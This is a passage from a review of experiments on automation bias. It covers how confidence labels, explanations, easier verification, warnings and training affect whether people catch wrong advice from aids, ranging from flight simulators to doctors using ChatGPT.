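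Confidence information had no such benefit in the drone task. Of the 131 students, 67 saw each recommendation labelled "highly confident" or "somewhat confident". The figures from Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft show that these students took notice of the labels.

| | Somewhat confident | Highly confident |
|---|---|---|
| Recommender actually right | 60% | 90% |
| Right advice accepted | 87% | 91% |
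| Wrong advice rejected | 74% | 64% |
| Time for a correct decision | 12.0 seconds | 10.3 seconds |

The label made students more careful in one half of the missions and less careful in the other. These effects roughly cancelled out, so students with labels did no better overall than those without them. Contrary to the experimenters' expectations, a low-confidence label did not send students to the bar graphs, where they would have found the mistake. When the label was "somewhat confident", students rejected 75% of wrong advice with the graphs and 74% without them.

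These results may differ from the pilots' because low confidence meant something different in each experiment. In the icing experiment, low-confidence advice was right only 25% of the time, so a pilot who always did the opposite would usually have been correct, and some pilots reported doing this. The same rule would have failed in 60% of the drone missions labelled "somewhat confident". The pilots' gain is therefore weak evidence that confidence ratings lead people to check more carefully. Doing the opposite of low-confidence advice could have produced much of the gain, although it would also have meant rejecting such advice when it was right.

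### Explanations of AI advice

More recent experiments have also found that people can use an aid more without using it more critically. In *Transparent systems, opaque results*, Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025) used a simplified ship-collision task with an imperfect aid. In their first experiment, some people were told before the task which features of the situation the aid took into account. They followed the aid more and performed better as a result. In the second, showing estimates of the aid's confidence beside its recommendations brought no benefit.

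In the second experiment, participants followed the aid less on harder problems, whereas the load explanation predicts that they would rely on it more. However, the aid was also less reliable on those problems, and Pharmer and colleagues attribute the drop to a loss of trust. Greater difficulty might have increased reliance if the aid had stayed equally reliable. Trust is not a full explanation either, since participants' trust ratings were only weakly related to how often they followed the aid.

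Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the hidden layer*, looked at how an explanation might help and harm at once. They asked 200 people online whether each of 12 used cars was worth more or less than $15,000. Participants answered, saw an AI system's answer and could then change their own. For 102 of them, the AI's answer came with an explanation of how much each feature of the car had influenced it. The researchers had altered some of the data so that the AI was right only half the time. That is no better than guessing, so an explanation could help only by exposing the AI's mistakes.

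After the task, participants rated how clear the AI's reasoning was, how competent it seemed and how far it was responsible for the outcome. People who saw explanations found the reasoning clearer. A statistical model then divided the relationship between perceived clarity and negative consultations (switches from right answers to wrong ones) into three paths:

- directly, −0.255
- through greater trust in the AI's competence, 0.796 × 0.265 = +0.211
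- through giving the AI more of the responsibility, 0.664 × 0.327 = +0.217

The total is +0.173, so people who found the AI clearer made more negative consultations overall. Matschak and colleagues interpret this to mean that understanding the AI helped, but the tendency to trust it and hand it responsibility outweighed that benefit. If so, lowering cognitive load would not solve the problem. The researchers had already limited the number of features in each explanation to avoid overloading people.

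The evidence for these opposing effects is weaker than the calculation makes it look, because the experimenters controlled only who saw explanations. Participants rated clarity, trust and responsibility, and someone who had just followed the AI several times might have rated it as clear and competent to justify having done so. Ratings of clarity and trust were also closely correlated (0.77), so their effects are hard to separate. Seeing explanations was only weakly correlated with making negative consultations (0.105), equivalent to about 0.3 more per person over the 12 cars, with a rough 95% confidence interval from 0.1 fewer to 0.7 more. There is no sign that explanations protected people, but the experiment does not establish that they did harm.

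In *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, Romeo and Conti (2025) reviewed 35 studies with 19,774 participants. They concluded that explanations may make an AI system more acceptable but are often not enough to improve decisions or reduce automation bias. In one of the studies, 92 radiologists read mammograms, some with heatmaps marking the areas behind the AI's suggestion. The heatmaps improved accuracy only when the suggestion was right. When it was wrong, the heatmaps tended to encourage over-diagnosis, probably because the radiologists concentrated on the marked areas and neglected the others. In another study, 41 pharmacists and doctors screening chemotherapy prescriptions saw several types of explanation, and none clearly helped them spot wrong recommendations.

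The review also shows that both complex and simple explanations can cause problems. Complex explanations increased cognitive load in a study of personnel selection with 1,403 participants. But when 220 psychiatrists chose antidepressants with an AI system's help, explanations with little information were the most misleading when the AI was wrong. Short explanations are easy to absorb partly because they omit details, but those details might expose a mistake. Similarly, in a study of recruitment, people checked less when a dashboard combined a candidate's education, skills and personality into a single score, though their decisions were no worse.

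Romeo and Conti treat cognitive overload as one of the most important causes of automation bias, relying partly on Lyell and Coiera's more tentative 2017 review. Most of the newer studies measured how often people agreed with wrong AI advice, which includes mistakes they would have made without it. More usefully, Romeo and Conti suggest that explanations should prompt people to verify the advice. In one study they include, Vasconcelos and colleagues found that explanations could reduce overreliance, depending on how much effort they saved people in a hard task.

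## Displays that make advice easier to check and correct

An explanation can make an aid's mistakes easier to find, or it can just give people more to read. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue that people decide whether to check advice by weighing the likely benefit against the effort, often without being aware of it. If so, a designer who wants people to catch mistakes has to reduce the effort of checking, not just the effort of deciding.

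### When checking is worth the effort

In a simple version of this argument, checking is worthwhile when:

chance the aid is wrong × chance that checking reveals the error × cost of the error > cost of checking

Suppose, with invented numbers, that prescribing software is wrong in 4% of cases, a check reveals half of its errors, and catching an error saves the doctor an hour of work. Checking then saves an average of 0.04 × 0.5 × 60, or 1.2 minutes per case, so a two-minute check is not worthwhile. The table shows how changes to the software could alter this.

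| Invented design | Expected gain from checking | Cost of checking | Worth checking? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original software | 1.2 minutes | 2 minutes | No |
| Check takes 30 seconds | 1.2 minutes | 0.5 minutes | Yes |
| Check reveals 90% of errors | 2.2 minutes | 2 minutes | Yes |
| Check takes 30 seconds, software wrong in 1% of cases | 0.3 minutes | 0.5 minutes | No |

The last row shows that a more accurate aid needs to be even quicker to check. The third row shows that factors other than speed also matter. In the prescribing experiment, nearly half the students who opened the drug reference entry that contradicted a false alert still accepted the alert, so a clearer entry might have helped more than a faster link to it.

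Making a decision easier can discourage checking if it increases the extra effort needed to check the advice rather than simply accept it. Suppose a doctor has to open the patient's record to write a prescription, and while there can compare the recommended dose with the kidney result in 20 seconds. If a new version of the software lets the doctor accept the dose with one click, without opening the record, the decision takes less work, but the same check now adds a minute instead of 20 seconds.

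The inequality leaves out the time needed to correct an error and the time lost when people who check advice reject it even though it was right. If correcting the error takes 20 minutes in the example, catching it saves only 40 minutes of the hour, and the expected gain falls from 1.2 minutes to 0.8. If people wrongly rejected only 2% of the right advice, and each mistake again wasted an hour, the expected loss would be 0.96 × 0.02 × 60, or about 1.15 minutes, which would cancel nearly all of the original 1.2-minute gain.

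Seriously harming a patient is also far worse than spending an hour on extra work. A hospital that counted the full harm would want doctors to check much more often. But how often doctors check depends on the consequences they notice themselves and on how often they think the software is wrong, which they may underestimate.

People may skip checking because of the time and effort it takes, and a heavy workload adds to this because two minutes are harder to spare when other patients are waiting. If that is a choice, rewarding people for right answers should make them check more. The simplest version of the load explanation is that they have no capacity left to check, in which case rewards should do little.

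### Checking a path through a maze

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested these predictions in five online experiments with 731 people. Participants had to work out which of four exits a maze led to, with a suggestion from a simulated AI system that was right 80% of the time. Some saw only the suggested exit. Others also saw the system's path through the maze, which went through a wall whenever the suggestion was wrong. They could therefore check the suggestion by following the path instead of solving the maze themselves.

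In the first experiment, 340 people worked on small, medium or large mazes. Without the path, they accepted wrong suggestions far more often in medium mazes than in small ones. Drawing the path made no clear difference in small or medium mazes, but in large ones it substantially reduced how often people accepted wrong suggestions. If the estimates are in log-odds, as they appear to be, the odds of accepting a wrong suggestion in a large maze were about 5.7 times as high without the path (95% credible interval 2.4 to 16). At that ratio, drawing the path would reduce an acceptance rate of 60%, for example, to about 21%.

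The increase in accepted errors from small to medium mazes does not clearly show that verification complexity increases automation bias, because the experiment had no group solving the test mazes without suggestions. People make more mistakes of their own in harder mazes, and anyone who gave up and guessed would pick the AI's wrong exit a quarter of the time. The drop in accepted errors when people saw the path is better evidence that the path reduced automation bias, because people with and without it had mazes of the same size and should have made about the same number of mistakes unaided.

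The form of the explanation also mattered. Another 170 people received the path as a list of directions (such as "left, up, right"), which they had to trace through the maze themselves. They accepted more wrong suggestions than people who saw the line, and about as many as people with no explanation. The list contained the same information as the line but did not make checking much easier. This comparison is slightly less reliable because Vasconcelos and colleagues recruited this group separately instead of randomly assigning everyone to the list or the line.

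In another version, the line turned blue after it crossed a wall. None of the 15 people who saw this accepted a wrong suggestion, but each had only three chances to accept one, so the true rate could still be several per cent. The design is also unrealistic, because software that could detect its own mistakes this reliably could withhold the wrong advice.

Participants also accepted fewer wrong suggestions when they were paid more for right answers. In an experiment with 114 people and large mazes, they earned 1 cent for each right answer in one half of the task and 50 cents in the other. The effect of pay suggests that at least some of their errors came from a choice not to check. The drawn path had a larger effect in the same experiment. If the estimates are interpreted as log-odds, it reduced the odds of accepting a wrong suggestion by a factor of about 12, compared with 2.5 for the higher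 payment.

In the last experiment, people could give up part of their payment to get the path as well as the suggestion. They gave up more for it in medium mazes than in small ones, and more for a drawn path than for written directions. This fits the argument about effort, but people may have wanted the path as a convenient way to get an answer rather than as a way to check the suggestion.

These are the clearest results in favour of explanations, but they depend on an unusual feature of mazes. A line that reaches an exit without crossing a wall proves that the exit is right. Most AI advice comes instead with heatmaps or lists of influential features. As Vasconcelos and colleagues acknowledge, these give a rough idea of what influenced the advice but do not necessarily show whether it is correct. This may be why greater transparency has often led people to accept more right advice without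 rejecting more wrong advice.

Some clinical advice could be made easier to check, like the advice in the maze. An alert about a drug interaction could show the relevant sentence from a drug reference beside the patient's list of medicines, so that the doctor could compare them at a glance. This would help doctors recognize false alerts, but it would not help when the software misses a problem, because no alert would appear.

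### When rejecting advice takes extra work

In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when people have to correct the errors they find. They asked 2,784 people online to mark ten greenhouse gas emissions figures, which an AI system had supposedly extracted from tables in company reports, as correct or incorrect. A randomly chosen half also had to enter the right figure whenever they marked one as incorrect. The results cover the last seven tables, four of which came with a wrong figure.

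People who had to correct the AI's wrong figures rejected fewer figures than people who only had to mark them. They missed more errors, as the argument about effort predicts, but they also rejected fewer correct figures. Their overall accuracy was 68%, compared with 66% for the other group, and a regression that adjusted for other differences between participants found no change in accuracy. The abstract emphasises that people engaged less and accepted more errors, but not that they rejected fewer correct figures.

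One explanation is that the extra work made people reluctant to reject anything. Another is that looking for the right figure served as a check, because someone who suspected an error, searched the table and arrived at the same figure as the AI would have withdrawn the objection. Both may be true, and the results do not separate them.

One unusual table, from BlackBerry, probably also affected the accuracy results. Judging it required knowing two ways to count emissions from purchased electricity. The AI's figure was right, but only 21% of participants judged it correctly. A general reluctance to reject figures would have improved accuracy on this table even if no one checked more carefully.

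Making advice quicker to check would also not help people catch errors that they don't know enough to recognize. People caught 82% of figures with mistaken digits and about 77% of those taken from the wrong year or category. But they caught only 31% of the errors that required them to understand the rules for what counted as a valid figure, even though those rules were at the bottom of every screen.

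A bonus did not improve accuracy in this experiment, unlike in the maze experiment. Half the participants could earn an extra £0.75 if they were among the most accurate 10%. The average participant could therefore expect to gain only 7.5 pence in total, and catching one more error would have improved the chance of winning only slightly. In the maze experiment, each right answer was worth 50 cents. This result is therefore weak evidence against the argument that people weigh the effort of checking against the reward. Participants may also have been doing their best already, as Beck and colleagues suggest.

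Participants were no more vigilant when the first three figures they saw were all wrong than when all three were right. Among the 1,230 who had reported their general attitudes to AI in a survey a week earlier, those with less favourable attitudes missed fewer errors and were more accurate overall, although they also rejected more correct figures. This is a correlation, but it fits the inequality, since someone who expects the AI to be wrong has more to gain from checking.

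Beck and colleagues suggest that one group of people could judge the AI's output while another corrects the rejected items, so that nobody saves work by approving an error. They did not test this, and it might increase false rejections, since people who did not have to make corrections wrongly rejected more items. The experiment had no group working without AI figures, so it measured how often people accepted errors, not automation bias itself.

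### Warnings and summary scores in hiring

*Check the box!* (Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues, 2023) tested whether people check more when they expect errors and when the display gives more detail. In this hiring experiment, 93 people, mostly psychology students, chose the best five of ten applicants for each of two jobs. A dashboard rated the applicants, supposedly using AI. For each job, it overrated two applicants who lacked an essential requirement and underrated one because it had not recognised an academic title. Participants could discover these mistakes only by opening the applicants' profiles.

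All participants received basic instructions. One group also read that similar systems had made errors and that they should check the dashboard's ratings. Another read that data protection law made them responsible for the decision and that they would have to explain it afterwards. In each group, some people saw a single percentage score for each applicant, and the rest saw separate ratings for education, abilities and personality.

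The warning about errors led to more checking, though only on some measures. For the first job, warned participants opened an average of 15.2 detailed profile pages, compared with 8.3 for those given basic instructions. For the second job, the groups differed clearly only in how much they used transcripts of applicants' conversations with a chatbot, and these transcripts did not reveal the dashboard's mistakes. The reminder of responsibility had no significant effect on checking.

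None of this produced significantly better choices.

| Average number of right applicants chosen, out of five | First job | Second job |
|---|---|---|
| Basic instructions | 4.10 | 4.46 |
| Warning about errors | 4.39 | 4.39 |
| Reminder of responsibility | 4.16 | 4.19 |

Warned participants rated their own decisions more highly (4.26 out of 5, compared with 3.72 for those given basic instructions), but two of the four questions used for that rating asked how thoroughly they had considered the information and checked the dashboard. Scores for actual decisions were high in every group, which left little room for improvement. People who opened more profile pages tended to choose better applicants, but they may also have been more careful or capable in other ways.

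The single score made the decision quicker without clearly changing how much people checked. For the first job, participants with that score spent 106 seconds on the opening screen, compared with 181 seconds for those with separate ratings. In their review, Romeo and Conti interpret the shorter time as reduced checking, but the mistakes were not visible on the opening screen. The groups did not differ significantly in their use of the profile pages or in how many right applicants they chose. Kupfer and colleagues recommend less aggregated data to reduce automation bias and improve decisions, but these results do not support that recommendation.

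The separate ratings gave participants more to read but did not make the dashboard's mistakes easier to find. A better test of the argument about the effort of checking would show each essential requirement beside the evidence for it in the applicant's CV, so that participants could easily see an unmet requirement without opening other pages.

### Moving the automated display

In *Automation-Induced Monitoring Inefficiency*, Singh and colleagues (1997) tested whether people neglect automation because it is inconvenient to look at. The researchers moved the automated engine gauges to the centre of the screen from the edge, where they had been in the original flight simulations, away from the manual tasks. Twelve people who were not pilots did the same three tasks as in the 1993 experiment. They too monitored poorly when the automation's reliability stayed constant, but not when it changed.

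The study had only 12 participants, and all of them used the central display, so the comparison with a display at the edge relies on earlier experiments. Singh and colleagues found no sign that participants were sacrificing one task to do better at another. Like Skitka's students, the participants seem to have neglected the automation without doing much better on the other tasks.

Duley and colleagues went further in another 1997 experiment by laying the automated display over the manual task, so that people had to look at it. That did not remove complacency either, so looking in the right direction is evidently not enough. A central display saves an eye movement, but people still have to read the gauges and judge whether anything is wrong, and they have no more reason than before to expect a failure.

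*The performance and workload effects of task relocation during automation* reports a related experiment with 11 pilots. When automation took over target acquisition, the experimenters moved the display for that task nearer to or further from a display with a similar function. The pilots performed better with the automation than without it, but putting the related displays together did not improve performance or workload as expected. The experiment measured tracking, response times and responses to targets, so it has less bearing on whether people notice an automation failure.

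Making advice easier to see can also make its mistakes more harmful. In a visual search experiment with head-mounted displays, arrows and small maps showing a target's location worked better than a picture of the target. They helped people find the target faster but didn't help them detect a wrong location. When the cue was wrong, which was rare, the most effective type also led to more automation bias, with people following it without carefully examining the images.

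### Clearer patient records

Clinical researchers have shown that better displays can reduce cognitive load. In a randomised crossover study, 20 intensive-care doctors reviewed patients and answered clinical questions about them, using a standard electronic record for four patients and a new interface that prioritised the most useful information for another four. The standard record contained a median of 1,008 pieces of data per patient, and the new interface contained 102.

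| Median result | Standard record | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Task load score | 58 | 38.8 |
| Time for the first patient | 145 seconds | 93 seconds |
| Time for the fourth patient | 112 seconds | 54 seconds |
| Errors per doctor | 2 | 0.5 |

The new interface lowered load and reduced errors, which is a good reason to improve patient records. But the study did not test wrong advice, since the doctors were interpreting patient data rather than deciding whether to accept a recommendation. A clearer record might make a recommendation easier to check, because the doctor could find the relevant results sooner. However, the designers of an interface that hides nine-tenths of the data have to judge what matters. If the interface left out an important result, a doctor who had come to rely on it might not look for that result elsewhere.

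Lower workload does not always mean fewer errors. Another intensive-care display reduced clinicians' task load scores by about 23 points compared with a standard record, but did not significantly reduce errors. In *Association of the Usability of Electronic Health Records With Cognitive Workload*, doctors using an enhanced record scored 98% for performance, compared with 68% for doctors using the original version, but the groups' self-rated workload did not differ significantly (49 and 53). Most of the performance gap came from patients who had missed a follow-up appointment. However, doctors using the original version blinked less often, which the researchers interpret as a sign of higher workload.

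Ratings are even harder to interpret when software does part of the judging. *An Intelligent Trial Eligibility Screening Tool Using Natural Language Processing* describes a tool that helps clinicians decide whether patients qualify for clinical trials. The tool reduced median ratings for both effort and time pressure from 14 to 9 compared with the standard record, but did not significantly reduce mental demand. It may have spared clinicians a tedious search, or they may have checked less for themselves. To tell which, researchers would need to know how often clinicians accepted the tool's mistakes.

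A new display can also draw people away from the information they need for checking. The review *Novel Interface Designs for Patient Monitoring Applications in Critical Care Medicine* describes an experiment in which some participants had an additional display that brought a patient's measurements together. Everyone with only the traditional monitor recognised that the simulated patient was losing blood, but three people with the new display did not. Eight participants stopped using the traditional monitor once they had the new display. The designers then rearranged the display to give priority to the items participants had looked at most, which were not necessarily the ones that would have revealed the bleeding.

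## Training in automation errors

When a display does not make an aid's mistakes obvious, users have to look for them, and training might teach them to do so. It could make the main task familiar enough to leave capacity for checking, teach users to divide their attention better, or change what they expect of the aid. If the load explanation is right, practice at the main task should help. Changing expectations could help even users who already have spare capacity, by giving them a reason to use it for checking.

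### Practice and divided attention

Singh and colleagues (2001) gave people up to 60 minutes of practice at the manual tasks in a flight simulation. The practice did not reduce complacency when they later monitored automation as well. If people were complacent only because the manual tasks used up the attention they needed for monitoring, those who had mastered the tasks should have caught more of the automation's failures.

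An hour of practice may be too short to make tracking a target effortless, so this is only modest evidence against the load explanation. People may also use the capacity that practice frees to track more accurately, and still neglect the gauges.

Metzger and colleagues (2000) tried to teach people directly how to divide their attention, using variable-priority training. Trainees do several tasks at once and are told to favour one for a while, then another, so that they learn how much their performance on each task drops when they attend to it less. People trained this way showed a trend towards less complacency, but no clear effect. Both experiments concerned failures to monitor automation, so they do not show how such training would affect someone who has to judge a recommendation.

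### Instructions, prompts and lessons about errors

Skitka's experiment with 144 students, described earlier, also tested whether instructions could change how people treat an aid. All the students received the usual warning that the aid, unlike the gauges and map, could be wrong. The researchers told one group that they could check the aid's directives against those instruments, and a second group that they had to. They also required a third group to check, and taught them about people's tendency to rely too much on such aids, the two kinds of error this causes and how to avoid them. Half of all the students saw the word "Verify" with every directive.

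The aid gave six wrong directives and failed to announce six events. Skitka reports averages for commission errors, counting each pair of students as one crew.

| Instruction | Commission errors, out of six | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Can verify | 3.84 | 1.61 |
| Must verify | 3.31 | 2.12 |
| Must verify, with a lesson on automation errors | 2.59 | 1.72 |

Neither the "Verify" prompt nor the instruction to verify had a significant effect. The prompt appeared with both right and wrong directives, so it didn't show which ones needed checking. Students who had the lesson made 1.25 fewer commission errors than those who learned only that they could verify, a reduction of about a third. With 32 crews in each group, a rough 95% confidence interval for that reduction is 0.4 to 2.1 errors.

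Whether the lesson worked better than the plain instruction is less certain. Skitka reports a significant difference between those two groups, but the averages and standard deviations give a rough interval from 0.2 more errors with the lesson to 1.7 fewer. The test statistic reported for the overall effect of training, F(2, 72) = 12.80, also looks wrong, because the figures in the table imply an F of about 3.8. That is still significant (p = 0.03) but much weaker evidence. The plain instruction may have helped a little too, since the data are compatible with anything from 0.4 more errors to 1.5 fewer.

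Omission errors averaged 1.85 out of six, and neither the training nor the prompt changed them significantly. Checking a directive takes one glance when the aid issues it, but catching an unannounced event requires scanning the gauges and map throughout the session while steering with the joystick, which is a much bigger change in behaviour. Students without an aid in Skitka's other experiment did the same scanning and missed almost nothing, so it was within students' capacity.

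That other experiment also shows why a general warning may achieve little. The students with the aid underestimated its accuracy, guessing that 82% of its directives were right when 94% were, yet they still followed about two-thirds of the wrong ones. The lesson in the later experiment covered how people tend to behave with such an aid, which students were less likely to know already.

Students who thought that the aid gave more wrong directives made fewer commission errors (a correlation of −0.44). Skitka's text describes this relationship backwards, as though people who considered the aid more reliable made fewer errors. Expecting more wrong directives may have made these students more careful, but students who caught more of the aid's mistakes would also have had reason to estimate that it made more.

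A parallel study with 48 professional pilots found no effect of training. Pilots may have habits that a short lesson cannot change. But the pilots in this study flew in two-person crews, which left at most 24 crews to divide among the types of training, so it could easily have missed an effect as large as the one found in students.

### Experiencing the aid's failures

Trainees can also learn that an aid makes mistakes by encountering some during training. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey tested this in 2008 with a simulation of the life-support system in a remote space capsule. When something went wrong, an alarm sounded and an aid offered a diagnosis. The operator could accept it or first open the readings needed to check it. Trainees who received wrong diagnoses during training later checked more of these readings than other trainees, but still fewer than they needed to verify the diagnosis.

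The benefit may be limited to the kind of failure people have experienced. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, trained 24 people on a similar simulation. Some experienced faults for which the aid gave no alarm, while the others were only told that failures might occur. Those who had experienced missed alarms watched the system more carefully and made fewer omission errors, but they were no more careful with the aid's diagnoses and made no fewer commission errors. This is understandable, because missed alarms give people a reason to check the system when no alarm sounds but little reason to doubt a diagnosis when one appears.

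Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) studied wrong diagnoses in a larger experiment, reported in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*. They randomly assigned 88 engineering students to four groups of 22. All the students had learned to diagnose the faults by hand and had been warned that the aid was imperfect and that they should check its diagnoses. For half of them, the aid's first diagnosis in the main session was wrong. Everyone then received either five or 20 correct diagnoses in a row, followed by a wrong one. The table shows how many students followed that last diagnosis.

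| Correct diagnoses beforehand | No earlier failure | Earlier failure |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 of 22 | 0 of 22 |
| 20 | 3 of 22 | 2 of 22 |
| Total | 9 of 44 (20%) | 2 of 44 (5%) |

The commission error rate was about 16 percentage points lower among students with one earlier failure. The published test gives p < 0.03, but Fisher's exact test, which is better suited to such small counts, gives p = 0.049. A longer run of correct diagnoses did not significantly increase errors. Among students with no earlier failure, longer runs were associated with fewer errors, whereas we would expect more if each success made people more careless.

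Students' trust in the aid dropped sharply after the early failure and recovered slowly over the next 15 or so correct diagnoses, but never reached that of students who had seen no failure. Their checking did not decline as their trust recovered. Over four half-hour blocks of the simulation, they opened 97.4% of the readings they needed, compared with 92.0% for students with no earlier failure, and they did not take significantly longer to decide. The experiment did not test whether the extra checking would last for months.

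A clinical version might also be harder to arrange. In the simulation, a warning light stayed red after a wrong repair, so students soon found out they had been misled. A doctor who accepts a wrong diagnosis may never learn that it was wrong, so a course would have to plant wrong advice and then reveal the error.

Planting too many errors in training could lead doctors to check the software too often. In the invented prescribing example in the previous section, where the software was wrong in 4% of cases, a two-minute check was worthwhile only if the doctor thought the error rate was above about 7%. A doctor who saw errors in a fifth of training cases might then check everything. That would be sensible if an error could kill a patient, but it would waste time on trivial advice.

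These results seem to contradict a widely repeated statement from *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, that automation bias "cannot be prevented by training or instructions". Manzey co-wrote both papers, and the 2012 one recommends giving operators practical experience of automation failures. The two positions are consistent if "prevented" means eliminated. In that sense the statement is probably right, since a few students followed the wrong diagnosis even after an earlier failure, but this does not mean training has no effect. Two errors among 44 students is close to what people might make without any aid, since one of 14 students working unaided in a companion experiment misdiagnosed a fault in the same simulation.

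### Checking without taking in the evidence

That companion experiment also found a problem that more checking does not solve. Manzey and colleagues gave 42 engineering students one of three versions of the aid, while another 14 worked without one. The aid's first 18 diagnoses were right and the 19th was wrong. Eighteen of the 42 aided students (43%) accepted the wrong diagnosis, while one of the 14 unaided students (7%) misdiagnosed the same fault, so the automation bias was about 36 percentage points.

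The simulation hid each reading until the student clicked on it, then displayed it for ten seconds, so the records show which readings each student had opened before deciding. Of the 18 students who followed the wrong diagnosis, seven had skipped at least one of the readings needed to check it. The other 11 had opened all of them, and those readings plainly contradicted the aid.

Students who rejected the wrong diagnosis spent much longer on each reading than they had when the aid was right, while those who accepted it spent the same time as usual. Manzey and colleagues conclude that many had kept checking but no longer paid attention to what they opened. They compare this to inattentional blindness, in which people fail to notice something they are looking at. It may also explain the "looking but not seeing" in the prescribing experiment.

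In the experiment with 88 students, the researchers stopped the simulation immediately after the last decision and asked what the readings had shown. Five of the 11 students who followed the wrong diagnosis had opened all the readings they needed to check it. Only one of the five could report that the readings contradicted the diagnosis, and that student could not clearly explain why they had accepted it anyway. Of the 77 students who rejected the diagnosis, all but four could recall every reading they had checked.

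Three of the four students with faulty recall said that the nitrogen flow had been normal, as the aid's diagnosis implied, when it had been much too low. They may have read the number carelessly, seen what they expected to see, or altered the memory to fit the decision they had just made. The last two would be confirmation bias, which Manzey and colleagues think is unlikely because the students were well trained and the contradiction was clear. But confirmation bias would produce these same answers, and four students are too few to show which explanation is right.

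Whichever explanation is right, a measure that only makes people check more has a limited effect. If training had persuaded all seven incomplete checkers in the companion experiment to open every reading, and all seven had then noticed the problem, errors would have fallen from 18 to 11 out of 42, and 26% of the students would still have followed the aid. A hospital that audited whether staff had opened the relevant results would record those 11 as having checked properly.

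The experiment also suggests that an aid can make work easier without making people reliably notice its mistakes. Workload ratings fell most for students whose aid would carry out the repair as well as diagnose the fault, and these students did better at a simultaneous memory task. Five of the 14 still followed the wrong diagnosis, not significantly fewer than with the aids that did less.

Students checked slightly less thoroughly when checking was harder. While the aid was working correctly, they opened 97.6% of the necessary readings for the simplest faults and completed 91.1% of the necessary steps for the most complex ones, which also required them to try out control actions. This supports the idea that complex verification discourages checking. But students who followed the wrong diagnosis had opened about as many of the necessary readings as students who rejected it, so less thorough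 checking does not explain most of these errors.

### Doctors trained to use language models

The problem is harder with language models, because they can support a wrong diagnosis with fluent reasoning. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan between June and August 2025. All had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate a model's output critically.

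Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, using conventional resources and, if they wished, recommendations from the language model ChatGPT-4o. For half the doctors, the researchers inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the cases. Three reviewers scored each doctor's possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps, without knowing which group the doctor was in.

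| | Error-free advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points (−19.7 to −8.3) |
| Correct first-choice diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points (−26.6 to −10.0) |

These averages include the three cases in which both groups received sound advice. If the two groups did equally well on those, the errors lowered reasoning scores by about 28 points on the cases they affected. Using the advice was optional, and about 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician.

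The trial shows that wrong advice still misled doctors who had taken a 20-hour course. Every doctor in the trial had taken the course, so the results can't show whether it helped. Wrong advice might have affected untrained doctors more, or just as much. The figures also overstate automation bias because they compare doctors given wrong advice with doctors given right advice, rather than with doctors given none. The trial did not vary cognitive load, and both groups had the same time limit, an average of 12.5 minutes per case.

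*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) reports a follow-up trial in which 72 doctors, again trained in AI, worked on six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1. The advice again contained deliberate errors in three cases. Half the doctors also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a numerical rating and a coloured traffic light. The ratings came from three other language models. The doctors who saw this information scored 7.6 points higher than the rest (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

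The extra information therefore helped people who had already received the training. It may have prompted them to examine doubtful advice more closely, or they may have just discounted advice marked with a red light, much as some pilots did the opposite of low-confidence icing advice. If they just discounted it, their protection would depend on the other models detecting the error. Language models can make the same mistakes, so wrong advice could get a green light, which might do harm.

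### Qualification standards and clinical courses

Kahn and colleagues argue that organisations should set standards for what users must understand before they operate an automated system, and may need to requalify them when the system changes. They point out that car owners often receive new driver-assistance features through a software update, with written notes but no test. They also cite Boeing, which introduced flight-control software on the 737 Max without explaining it properly to pilots. Investigators linked the software to two crashes that killed 346 people. A hospital has the same problem if a supplier replaces the model behind a diagnostic tool and doctors keep relying on what they learned about the old one.

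Such standards would address ignorance of what a system does, which was not the main difficulty in the experiments. Skitka's students knew that the aid could be wrong, and Manzey and colleagues' students had all passed a test on diagnosing and managing the faults. Kahn and colleagues give a similar example themselves: Jon McNeill, then Tesla's president, tested Autopilot in 2016 and wrote that he became so comfortable that he drove past exits while absorbed in emails and calls. A qualification that required people to catch planted errors in a simulation would match the experimental evidence better than a written exam.

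Kahn and colleagues also compare how the US Army and Navy trained people to use similar missile-defence systems. Critics blamed the Army's "rote drills" for encouraging operators to trust its Patriot system too readily, and in 2003 Patriot units fired on friendly aircraft. The Navy placed more weight on human judgement. Yet in 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing nearly 300 people, although the ship's system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian and climbing.

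Kahn and colleagues take the Vincennes case to show that people taught to be sceptical of a system can still misread it. The training manual they quote, which warns that the identification equipment may be faulty, dates from 1991, after the incident, so it is weak evidence of what that crew had learned. The case does show that ignoring a correct system can be as deadly as following a wrong one. Training that aims only to lower trust could do harm, so trials should count how often trainees reject good advice as well as how often they accept bad advice. The reported results of Skitka's experiment cover only errors caused by the aid, so they cannot show whether the lesson also made students ignore correct directives.

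No trial seems to have added training in automation errors to an existing clinical curriculum and compared students who received it with students who did not. The closest is a pilot by Hayden, Blanco and colleagues (2026), *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*. They gave second-year medical students a lecture on what AI can and cannot do, followed by a diagnostic case in a web application. The students ranked the possible diagnoses, consulted an AI chatbot and ranked them again.

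Of the 185 students, 65 became more accurate after consulting the AI, 26 became less accurate and 94 did not change. Those with low initial scores gained most, though they also had the most room to improve. Students whose accuracy changed, for better or worse, rated the AI as more influential than the others did. Hayden and colleagues infer that students could not reliably tell good influence from bad, and recommend combining AI coursework with practice cases and a teacher-led discussion.

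The pilot cannot show whether the lecture protected anyone, because the whole class heard it before doing the case. Without the lecture, the number of students who did worse might have been 40, or it might still have been 26. Teachers could find out with little extra effort by randomly choosing half the class to do the case first and hear the lecture afterwards.

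## Fewer interruptions and alerts in clinical work

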